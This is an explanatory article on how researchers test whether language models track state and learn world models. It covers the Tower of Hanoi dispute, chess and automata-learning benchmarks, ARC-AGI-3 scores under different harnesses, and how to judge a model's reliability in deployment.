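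The formula can also underestimate how often a model fails. An early mistake may lead to a state unlike those in the training data, and further mistakes are more likely in such a state. For example, the chess networks of Balogh and Jelasity failed much more often in games that began with random moves.

Some researchers argue from the formula $p^T$ that language models are bound to fail at long tasks. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objects that their argument assumes models cannot recognise their own limits and adapt to them. A tester can check whether the formula holds by measuring accuracy at several task lengths and comparing the decline with the predicted one.

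### Shortcuts and written steps

Every transformer, including Othello-GPT, has a fixed number of layers, too few to update a state one step at a time over a long sequence in a single pass. It may still find the right state another way. For example, if a counter starts at position 3 on a line of five positions, its position after any legal sequence is 3 plus the number of "right" tokens minus the number of "left" tokens. A network can add up the whole sequence at once without working out the counter's position after each move.

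*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) shows that such shortcuts are common. Shallow transformers can imitate the step-by-step computations of finite automata, in some cases with a fixed number of layers regardless of sequence length. In the experiments, transformers learned these shortcuts through ordinary training. The shortcuts worked almost perfectly on sequences like those in training but were not robust on other kinds.

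The counter suggests one way this could happen. A network trained on sequences of up to 40 steps never has to subtract 99 lefts from 100 rights, so it may have learned the subtraction only for the totals in its training data. A program that updates the position one step at a time would not have this problem.

Writing out intermediate steps changes what a transformer can compute, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. If it writes down the counter's position after every move, each new position requires only one update from the last. The number of successive updates can then grow with the length of the text instead of being limited by the number of layers. But each written update is another chance to make a mistake, so errors can compound again.

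### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Reasoning models write out their steps, which should help them with long puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested this with four puzzles whose size can be varied. The best known, the Tower of Hanoi, has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

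In another puzzle, River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

Each model wrote a complete list of moves, and a program checked each move. A single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. The researchers suggested that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

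In a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, according to its acknowledgements, Lawsen found that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, so the test had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also points out that a long Hanoi solution may not fit into the model's output. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows solutions for 12 or 13 disks at most. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the unsolvable puzzles and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

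The output limit doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the full solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before the limit and argues that they chose to stop early, as one model's output had stated. But stopping early would leave a correct, unfinished list of moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after only 40 or 50 moves.

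A replication gives further evidence that the output limit is not the full explanation. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position with each request. It still began to fail at around eight disks, though they ran only ten attempts per size. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks on. In most of these attempts they made only legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

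Results on River Crossing changed greatly once the researchers used only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. This takes nearly 200 crossings but little planning, because one pair can stay in the boat and fetch the others one pair at a time. Moving four or five pairs in a boat that holds three was much harder, even though the solutions are far shorter, so the number of steps alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

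### What remains of the collapse

Part of the collapse comes from how the results are plotted. Every extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate per move would make accuracy drop steeply as disks are added. But a constant rate can't explain the whole drop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost every five-disk puzzle. If it solved 95% of them, and its error rate per move stayed the same, it should have solved about

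$$0.95^{255/31}\approx 66\%$$

of the eight-disk puzzles, where its accuracy was in fact close to zero. Its error rate per move must have risen with the number of disks.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the failures. They reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose its most probable token. Its accuracy then collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of the puzzles with some randomness. Randomness was therefore not the main cause, but errors may still have compounded, because a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

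In another experiment, the prompt included a solution algorithm, but the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the difficulty was in carrying out the steps, since the algorithm determines every move. It is weaker evidence for the puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides. The algorithm for that puzzle tries possible moves and backtracks when they fail, so a model that follows it still has to search for a solution.

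The drop in written reasoning is harder to interpret because token counts alone can't distinguish between two explanations. Shojaee and colleagues see it as a limit on how models use extra computation, while Dellibarda Varela and colleagues see it as a sign that the model recognises a task it can't do.

The evidence still shows that several reasoning models from 2025 could not reliably carry out a long Hanoi solution, even with enough room to write it. It does not establish a fundamental barrier, because it comes from a few models released within months of each other. The earlier models had failed River Crossing with three pairs and a two-seat boat, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-seat boats.

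### Chess with the board supplied

A chess game also requires dozens of correct steps, but a tester can remove the need to remember them. *LLM CHESS* (December 2025) uses software to track the board. On each turn, the model can request the current position, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It receives no record of earlier moves. It loses if it makes three invalid attempts in a row or takes ten conversational turns without moving.

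Each model played 30 games against an opponent that chose its moves at random. These are the average results for 15 reasoning models and 29 others:

| How the game ended | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Model won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Model lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Model lost through an instruction-following error | 24.4% | 71.9% |

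The averages leave out more than ten models that scored zero, often because they could not follow the instructions. The best model, o3 at its medium reasoning setting, won every game. DeepSeek-R1 made instruction-following errors on only about 1.4% of its turns, but it took about 44 turns per game on average, so these errors lost it 60% of its games.

GPT-4o made no such errors, but it drew 90% of its games, most of which ran close to the limit of 100 moves per side. With the list of legal moves available, it could play legally throughout a game, but it usually could not beat an opponent that played at random.

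Many of the failures have more to do with the software than with chess. When the researchers put the board and the legal moves directly in the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a move, the score of o4-mini at its low setting rose from 73.3% to 96.7%, counting a draw as half a win. Removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score from 61.7% to 36.7% but raised o4-mini's from 73.3% to 86.7%. This last increase could be due to chance, since there were only 30 games per condition.

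*LLM CHESS* measures whether a model can repeat a simple procedure many times without departing from it, and its results cover models up to 2025. They don't show whether a model can track a game, because the software does that for it. The transcript tests that Toshniwal and colleagues introduced are better evidence on tracking.

### Working out the moves that led to a position

*RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026), a more recent chess test, gives the model a position and has it reconstruct moves that could have led there. In seven of the 12 tasks, the model must produce a complete legal game that reaches the position in a specified number of single moves, between 35 and 60. In four others it must find the only possible final moves, and in the remaining one it must find both possible last moves.

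OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its high reasoning setting, attempted each task twice without tools and twice with the ability to run code. It gave the wrong final answer in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and 18 of 24 with code. These rates greatly overstate how often the model fails, because Pricope chose most of the tasks after seeing it fail on them. In the earlier pool of 58 tasks, which gives a fairer measure, the model failed at least one of its two attempts without code on 47 tasks.

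The comparison with and without code has a similar flaw. Selecting tasks the model failed without code makes later attempts with code look better, even if the code does not help.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the totals. In one task, the model wrote a legal game of 47 single moves when the task required 45. It then claimed that 45 was impossible because a pawn on g6 blocks a bishop. In the published solution, the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn gets there. The model followed the rules for all 47 moves, but it treated the pawn as if it were on g6 throughout the game.

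In another task, it wrongly rejected a king move because the king was in check beforehand. The rules forbid a move that leaves the king in check, so a move that escapes check is legal, and any chess program applies this rule correctly.

Reconstructing a game requires searching through many possible histories, and proving that an ending is unique means ruling out all the others, so such errors do not mean that the model loses track of the board during normal play. Pricope also cites a rating of 1531 for the same model at the same setting on ChessBench, a separate test of ordinary play. The best rating that *LLM CHESS* reported was about 758, for o3 at its low setting. The two scales differ, so the higher rating is only a rough sign of progress.

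### Language models as simulators

A simulator must work out what each action changes, not just choose a legal move. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models as simulators of text-based environments, the role that *Qwen-AgentWorld* calls a "language world model". In one environment, ALFWorld, an agent finds and moves objects around a house.

The researchers compared prompted models with small models they fine-tuned on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. For each environment, the table shows results for the best prompted model, given three examples, and for a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters. The last column shows how reliable the fine-tuned model's longer simulations were.

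| Environment | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Consistency over an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

To measure consistency, Li and colleagues had an agent complete a task in the simulation, then replayed its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agent's success rate when it acted directly in the real environment.

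The compounding formula can mislead, as it does for TextWorld. With 70.6% accuracy per step, only about 3% of simulations would get through ten steps if errors were independent and any one of them made the simulation fail. Yet TextWorld's consistency is 0.92. Many of the steps marked wrong are probably harmless, because the same TextWorld state can be described in several ways and the test accepts only one. The simulator also receives only part of the starting state in TextWorld, whereas it receives all of it in ALFWorld and SciWorld.

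The consistency score compares overall success rates, so a simulator can score well even if it is wrong about many details that do not affect the outcome. The averages also hide differences between agents. In TextWorld, the simulator reported success in every game played by GPT-4o mini, a weak agent, but only 69.4% of those action sequences worked in the real game. Most of the simulator's training data came from GPT-4o, and agents that behave differently can lead to situations that were rare in that data.

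In WebShop, the main difficulty was inventing search results, which no rule determines. Starting the simulation with real results raised its consistency for the GPT-4o agent from 56% to nearly 100%, so information from the real environment can stop a simulation from drifting.

### Keeping a world running

*WORLD AGENT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a program store the state for the model. The model receives a story in instalments and uses tools to update a simulated world to match. If a courier hands a guard a card that opens a gate, the model has to record both the handover and the open gate. One score measures how many of the required events and other elements are in place, and a second measures whether the events have the right causes, order and timing.

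The easiest level gives the model the objects, their types and what they can do. The middle level leaves the model to define what the objects can do, and the hardest gives it only a map. All eight models did worse as they were given less. Between the first instalment at the easiest level and the last at the hardest, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash's completion score fell from 0.907 to 0.591, and the score of Qwen-3.8-Max, the strongest model, fell from 0.942 to 0.766.

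These drops combine two effects, since scores also fell from one instalment to the next within each level. The completion scores also aren't fully comparable across levels, because the harder levels give the model more to build. The checks on causes allow a better comparison, because the story and its required causes stay the same at every level. On average, models passed 68.3% of these checks at the easiest level and 35.6% at the hardest. A language model judged which events had taken place, so some failures may be the judge's mistakes.

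In a second set of tasks, a program, not such a judge, scored the models' predictions. Models predicted how a world with fixed rules would change, and the program compared their predictions with the actual changes. The score, F1, combines the share of predicted changes that were right with the share of actual changes that the model predicted. When models had the written rules, their average F1 fell from 0.68 for the nearest predictions to 0.44 for the furthest. When they had only rough descriptions of the rules, it fell from 0.27 to 0.04.

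When models got the true state back after each action, the scores with rough descriptions fell only slightly, from 0.43 early on to 0.39 at the end. This is consistent with errors building up mainly when a model has to continue from its own predictions. But feedback can also help models learn the missing details of the rules, so the improvement is not all due to a corrected state.

### State kept outside the network

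In these tests the state may be in the network, in text that the model writes or in a separate program. This matters for what a good score says about the model:

| Test | Where the state is kept | What updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | The network's activations | The network |
| Tower of Hanoi with written steps | The model's own text | The network |
| Tower of Hanoi solved by a program | The computer's memory | A program that the model wrote |
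| *LLM CHESS* | Chess software | The software |
| *WORLD AGENT*, story tasks | A simulation program | The program, on the model's instructions |

To keep accurate written notes, the network has to turn the last note and the next action into a new state, which is what a transition rule does. Accurate notes over a long task are therefore good evidence that the model has learned the rules, even if it keeps no lasting record of the state in its activations. The notes themselves are not a world model in the sense of a representation inside the network. A probe adds little here, because if the model has just written down the position, a simple function could read it from the text, and the state would not count as learned by the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

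A model may also write notes and then ignore them. A tester can check for this by changing one entry in the notes, such as which peg a disk is on, and seeing whether the next moves fit the new position. This is the written equivalent of editing Othello-GPT's internal board. If the model continues with the usual solution, it is probably repeating one it memorized.

The case for accepting programs as answers is more contested. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models nearly always succeeded, though the experiment was small. Lawsen concludes that their reasoning was intact and that only the format of the original test had held them back. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data. They compare the models to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam,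 where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method.

Both sides have a point, but the program is weak evidence when the puzzle is famous. If a model wrote a correct program for a puzzle with newly invented rules, that would show it can state those rules exactly. It still wouldn't show that the model can track the state itself, because the computer does that when it runs the program.

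People also usually solve the Tower of Hanoi with the disks in front of them, which the exam comparison leaves out. They can see the current state and only have to choose the next move. A model that must list every move in advance is more like a person playing blindfolded. The step-by-step version with Gemini 2.5 Pro is fairer in this respect, so the model's failures at around eight disks are more informative than the failures in the original test.

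For someone who wants to use a model, whether the state stays correct matters more than where it is. So the test should include the same harness (the software that supplies the model's inputs, memory and tools) as the finished system. The harness's effect is hard to predict. A simpler set of actions raised o4-mini's chess score by 23 points, but Chen and colleagues got nearly the same scores from DeepSeek v4.1 Flash in two different harnesses.

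A reliable store does not guarantee a correct state either. The program in *WORLD AGENT* rejects changes with an invalid structure, but it does not check whether an event's preconditions have been met. If the model opens the gate before the guard has the card, the program will record the gate as open.

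## Letting the model discover hidden rules

In nearly all the tests so far, the model could have learned the rules in training or could read them in the prompt. A tester can also invent new rules and keep them secret, so the model has to work them out during the test, either from a fixed set of examples or by acting and seeing what happens.

A good result is then evidence that the model can build a world model of a new domain, which is different from having learned one in training. A model that does badly may have drawn the wrong conclusion from good evidence or, if it chose its own actions, never collected the evidence it needed.

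### Asking questions about a hidden automaton

Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, had language models identify a hidden finite automaton by asking questions about it, a task they call *agentic automata learning*. The automaton reads words made of letters such as a and b, one letter at a time. It accepts a word if the last letter leaves it in one of its accepting states, and otherwise rejects it. The test works as follows:

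1. A program generates an automaton with a chosen number of states and hides it from the model.
2. The model can ask a *membership query*, which is whether the automaton accepts a particular word.
3. The model can also ask an *equivalence query*. It proposes a complete automaton and asks whether it is the right one. If not, the program returns a counterexample, a word that one of the two automata accepts and the other rejects.
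4. The model succeeds when its proposal accepts exactly the same words as the hidden automaton.

Success therefore means recovering all the rules. Vafa and colleagues could only sample the continuations that their taxi networks allowed, but here the model writes out its automaton, and a program can check whether it matches the true one on every possible word.

The baselines are two classical algorithms, L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, and the newer TTT. Both always find the automaton.

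### A two-state automaton by hand

Suppose the automaton accepts every word with at least one b. L* first queries "b", which the automaton accepts, and then "a" and the empty word, which it rejects. The empty word and "b" must lead to different states, because the automaton accepts one and rejects the other. This is the Myhill-Nerode idea again, with acceptance in place of legal continuations.

L* has now found two states, and it needs to know where each letter leads from them. The answer for "a" is the same as for the empty word, so it assumes that "a" leads back to the start. It then asks about "bb" and "ba". The automaton accepts both, just as it accepts "b", so L* assumes that both letters lead from the second state back to itself:

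| State | Accepts? | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | No | State 1 | State 2 |
| 2 | Yes | State 2 | State 2 |

L* proposes this automaton as its sixth query, and the automaton is correct. In a more complicated case, two words that L* has not yet distinguished may lead to different states. Each counterexample reveals a state that L* had merged with another, so L* never needs more equivalence queries than the automaton has states.

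Menaged and colleagues also show what two language models did with this automaton. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed only three queries. It first proposed an automaton that accepts nothing and received the counterexample "bba", then proposed one that accepts everything and received "aaa". Its third proposal was correct, but it was partly a lucky guess, because the two counterexamples also fit the rules "starts with b" and "contains bb".

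Llama 3.3 70B took nine queries. After six membership queries, it proposed that the automaton accepts every word except the empty one, although an earlier answer had shown that the automaton rejects "a". The program returned "aa" as a counterexample. Llama then used a membership query to check whether the automaton accepts "aa", even though the counterexample had already shown that it does not.

### Results with more states

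Guessing becomes much harder as the automaton grows. With two letters and $n$ states, each of the $2n$ transitions can lead to any of $n$ states, and each state can accept or reject. That gives

$$n^{2n}\cdot 2^n$$

possible designs, although many of them accept the same words. There are 64 designs for two states and about $8\times10^{19}$ for nine.

The success rates fell accordingly:

| Learner | 4–5 states | 8–9 states |
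|---|---|---|
| L* and TTT | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85% | at most 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning at some steps | 15% | at most 25% |
| GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, without reasoning | 0% | 0% |

The sixth model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, also solved no more than 25% of the largest automata. When Gemini 3.1 Pro solved one of these, it used about 45.8% more queries than TTT. This figure excludes failed runs and is imprecise because so few runs succeeded. The experiment had 480 runs across six models. If these were spread evenly from two to nine states, each model attempted about 20 automata with eight or nine states, and a 25% success rate would be only five runs.

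To find out why runs failed, Menaged and colleagues took the answers the model had collected and ran three older algorithms on them, each of which infers an automaton from a fixed set of examples. If any of them found the hidden automaton, the model had enough evidence but misread it. If none did, the researchers concluded that the model had asked the wrong questions. All six models failed in both ways, but the weaker ones failed mostly by asking the wrong questions. The three algorithms can miss an automaton even when the evidence determines it, so the study may somewhat overstate how often poor questions caused the failure.

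The models also used their evidence less effectively as they gathered more of it. After about 60 queries, even DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most consistent model on this measure, used about 20% of its queries on questions whose answers followed from earlier ones, which L* and TTT never do.

L* was probably in the models' training data, but they don't seem to have followed it. No run repeated a classical algorithm's sequence of queries, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made more equivalence queries than the automaton had states in 92.5% of its runs. In the two-state example, it proposed simple automata until one fit. This approach works well when the answer has a simple description, but a randomly generated automaton with nine states usually doesn't have one.

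A model that could run code might solve every case by implementing L*. Like writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi, this would show that the model knows a suitable method, but not that it can keep track of the evidence itself.

### A study in which reasoning models did worse

A year earlier, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, had found that reasoning had the opposite effect. They tested four reasoning models and four others on transcripts of chess, poker, dice games and blackjack. Each game combined ordinary rules with special ones that the researchers had invented. In poker, for example, a special rule changed the ranking of hands to reward five consecutive prime numbers.

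The chess games had eight types of piece. Four moved in familiar ways and four followed special rules, such as moving any number of squares in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The model saw a short transcript, typically of 10 to 12 moves, and had to state how each piece moves. It could not ask questions or try a move. GPT-4o compared each answer with the true rule three times, and the majority verdict counted.

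Most models got more than 90% of the ordinary rules right. On one special chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. The gaps were similar in the other three games.

Jin and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of reasoning. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the model's belief and the right answer after step $k$. Then

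$$e_k=(1-\gamma_k\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1}-\gamma_k\varepsilon_k,$$

where $\alpha_k$ measures how relevant the step is, $\varepsilon_k$ is random error in carrying it out, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight that the model gives it. An irrelevant step does nothing to reduce the error, a misleading one ($\alpha_k<0$) increases it, and every step adds some noise. Jin and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps up to some number of steps and then starts to hurt.

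The equation alone does not imply such a turning point. If the weight is constant and the steps are independent and equally good on average, the expected squared error either keeps falling or keeps rising. Reasoning can help at first and hurt later only if something changes along the way, such as the quality of the questions the model generates for itself.

The experiment also has weaknesses as a test of reasoning. The versions of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ tested had 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 is far larger, so some of the gap may come from size. The scoring also depends on how a model words the rule. If "straight" means along a row or column, the special rule above lets a piece reach exactly the squares that are one to the side and any distance along. A model that described the rule this way would be right, but GPT-4o might not have matched the two descriptions.

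### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference is probably feedback. In the 2025 study, a model that inferred a wrong rule received no correction. It saw perhaps three moves for each piece, all of them legal, and legal examples alone rarely rule out a broader rule. Long reasoning could then build on the initial mistake. In the automata task, the model receives a counterexample to each wrong proposal and must reason about how it fits with all the earlier evidence.

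The two studies also tested different generations of models, and all eight in the earlier study date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The studies therefore don't contradict each other, but they don't show which difference matters most. A tester could find out by giving one current model the chess transcripts with its reasoning turned on and off, then repeating the experiment while letting the model propose moves and telling it whether they are legal. Jin and colleagues found that guiding the models' reasoning improved their accuracy without retraining, so those models may have failed because they organised their reasoning poorly.

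### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the basic mechanics. Later levels combine these with other mechanics.

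The games require only what the designers call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, collide and fall. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, the designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differ from each other. If one program that solved two games was at most half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. A program that pressed keys at random for a million steps also had to fail every level after the first.

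*Schema* (2026) describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that the organisers use for their own tests of models, and 55 private games for a competition.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official formula for a completed level,

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\;\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

where $a$ is the model's number of actions and $h$ is the median number among people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. An unfinished level scores zero. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose a model completes three levels of a six-level game:

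| Level | Weight | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 32 | 1.15 |
| 4 to 6 | 15 in total | – | Unfinished | 0 |

Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1\times1.00+2\times0.25+3\times1.15}{21}\approx 23.6\%.$$

The game score also cannot exceed the share of the total weight that the completed levels carry, here 6/21 or about 29%.

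A model can therefore make some progress and still score very low. If it completed only the first level of every six-level game, with three times as many actions as people needed, it would score about 0.5%.

The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that every tester solved them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an estimated score of 48% for the average tester.

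### From 0.50% to 99.9% in six months

These are some of the highest or most widely discussed results that the foundation obtained on the semi-private games:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March (rescored in April) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
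| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% |

The March figure is from the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*, and the May figure is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The result for Claude Opus 5 is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and both results for Astra are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

When the foundation tested Opus 4.8, it made a small change to the standard prompt, explicitly inviting models to carry notes from one action to the next. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores from before June may therefore be slightly too low to compare fairly with later ones, but the new prompt is unlikely to explain a rise from below 1% to 62.7%.

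Practice on similar games may account for more of it. The foundation believes that leading models had trained heavily on puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. Its evidence includes the fact that Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention the code. Companies could also generate games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 to train on. The rules of each hidden game would still be new to the model, but it would have practised discovering rules of this type. No published result separates the effect of such practice from that of a more general improvement.

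### What the harness changes

OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so badly and found two causes in the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

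The foundation replied that it uses one standard setup, without any company's special settings, so that comparisons are fair, as The Decoder reported. For Astra, it published results both ways. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The provider adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories. The scores depended on how much reasoning the model did:

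| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same network produced the results in both columns. It probably failed on the standard harness because it lost part of what it had discovered between one action and the next. Those failures do not show that it was unable to discover the rules, since it solved almost every game with the adapter. A model on the standard harness has to work out the rules and also predict which of its findings it will need later, which is a useful but separate skill.

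Oddly, in the standard column, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. This is another reason not to conclude from a single setup that reasoning helps or hurts the discovery of rules.

The appropriate score depends on the question. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the harnesses differed. The fair comparison between the models is 62.7% with 7.8%. For a comparison with people, the adapter score seems more appropriate, because people remember what they were thinking one move ago. It is also the better guide for anyone who will use the model with its reasoning kept.

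With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But only actions in the game count, so the model can try any number of moves in its reasoning without lowering its score. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

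### Evidence of a world model in the notes

Astra's notes are more direct evidence of a world model than its score. In one game it recorded the turn number and its position on the grid, and noted that it was facing west and carrying nothing. In another it wrote down the lengths of moving parts, the control that changes each one, and the order of its planned changes. ARC Prize describes these notes as compact symbolic world models. They contain both a state and rules for changing it, but they are text outside the network.

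The foundation also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it execute code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. Such checks can reveal errors in a model's rules before they cause a failure.

But a player can win a game without knowing all its rules. A mistaken belief about a mechanic does no harm if that mechanic never affects the winning route, whereas one wrong transition is enough to fail the automata task. People also designed the games to be learnable within minutes, while a random automaton has no structure to make it easier to learn. So we can't infer from the near-perfect game scores that Astra could recover a nine-state automaton. Nobody appears to have published that test for Astra, and the models that did badly on it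 are older. The foundation cautions that its games are deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals, and that the real world is more open-ended.

### Other harnesses and the competition

Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's harness, compared with 30.16% in the official test. The higher score is self-reported and presumably covers only the public games, since the organisers have not released the others. Developers can study the public games while they build a harness, so this score is weaker evidence of discovery than Astra's result on the semi-private set. It is still consistent with the other evidence that low official scores were partly due to the setup.

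The competition on private games is much more restrictive. Entries must finish within nine hours and have no internet access, so they cannot call a company's largest models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53. The gap between this score and Astra's scores reflects differences in models, computing time and games, so it does not show how much harder the private games are.

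## Judging how far a model can be relied on

Someone who deploys a model needs to know how often it will fail at a particular job. That depends on how well it handles each kind of case and on how often each kind comes up. Test scores usually don't measure how often each kind comes up in that job.

### Mixing common and rare cases

Suppose a delivery company has two route planners to choose from. Planner A relies on heuristics that suit ordinary trips. Planner B tracks the streets coherently but makes slightly more everyday mistakes. These are the shares of trips they complete:

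| Planner | Ordinary trips | Trips with a closed street |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.5% | 10% |
| B | 97.5% | 97.5% |

If a share $q$ of trips meets a closed street, A's overall success rate is

$$0.995(1-q)+0.10\,q = 0.995-0.895\,q.$$

A completes 98.6% of trips when 1% of trips meet a closure, and looks like the better planner. During a flood that closes streets on 20% of trips, A completes only 81.6%, while B completes 97.5%. They complete the same share when about 2.2% of trips meet a closure.

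This calculation weights all failures equally. If a failure on a closed street does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, A's expected harm is about 3.5 times B's even when only 1% of trips encounter a closure.

On the other hand, A's weakness doesn't matter if the company sends every trip with a closure to a human dispatcher. A failed coherence test matters only if the model will be used on the cases where it is incoherent. For instance, the taxi network trained on shortest paths was incoherent but rarely failed when nobody forced a detour. Long tasks make rare events more likely, though, because one could occur at any step.

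At one closure per 100 trips, a random sample of 500 trips would include only about five closures, too few to measure performance on them well. To show with 95% confidence that a planner fails on fewer than 1% of closures, a tester needs about 300 closures without a failure, which would take about 30,000 random trips. Creating the closures deliberately requires far fewer trips.

Coherence scores do not measure how often a model will fail either. The taxi model trained on random walks handled detours well despite its compression errors, and there is only weak evidence that inductive-bias scores predict performance on new tasks. These tests are more useful for finding the kinds of cases to try a model on.

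### When competence requires a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind prove that a world model can sometimes be inferred from behaviour. An agent that can achieve a sufficiently varied set of long-range goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which here means an estimate of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

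The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state and does not choose its actions at random.
- For every goal with up to $n$ subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

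A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. Under these assumptions, anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

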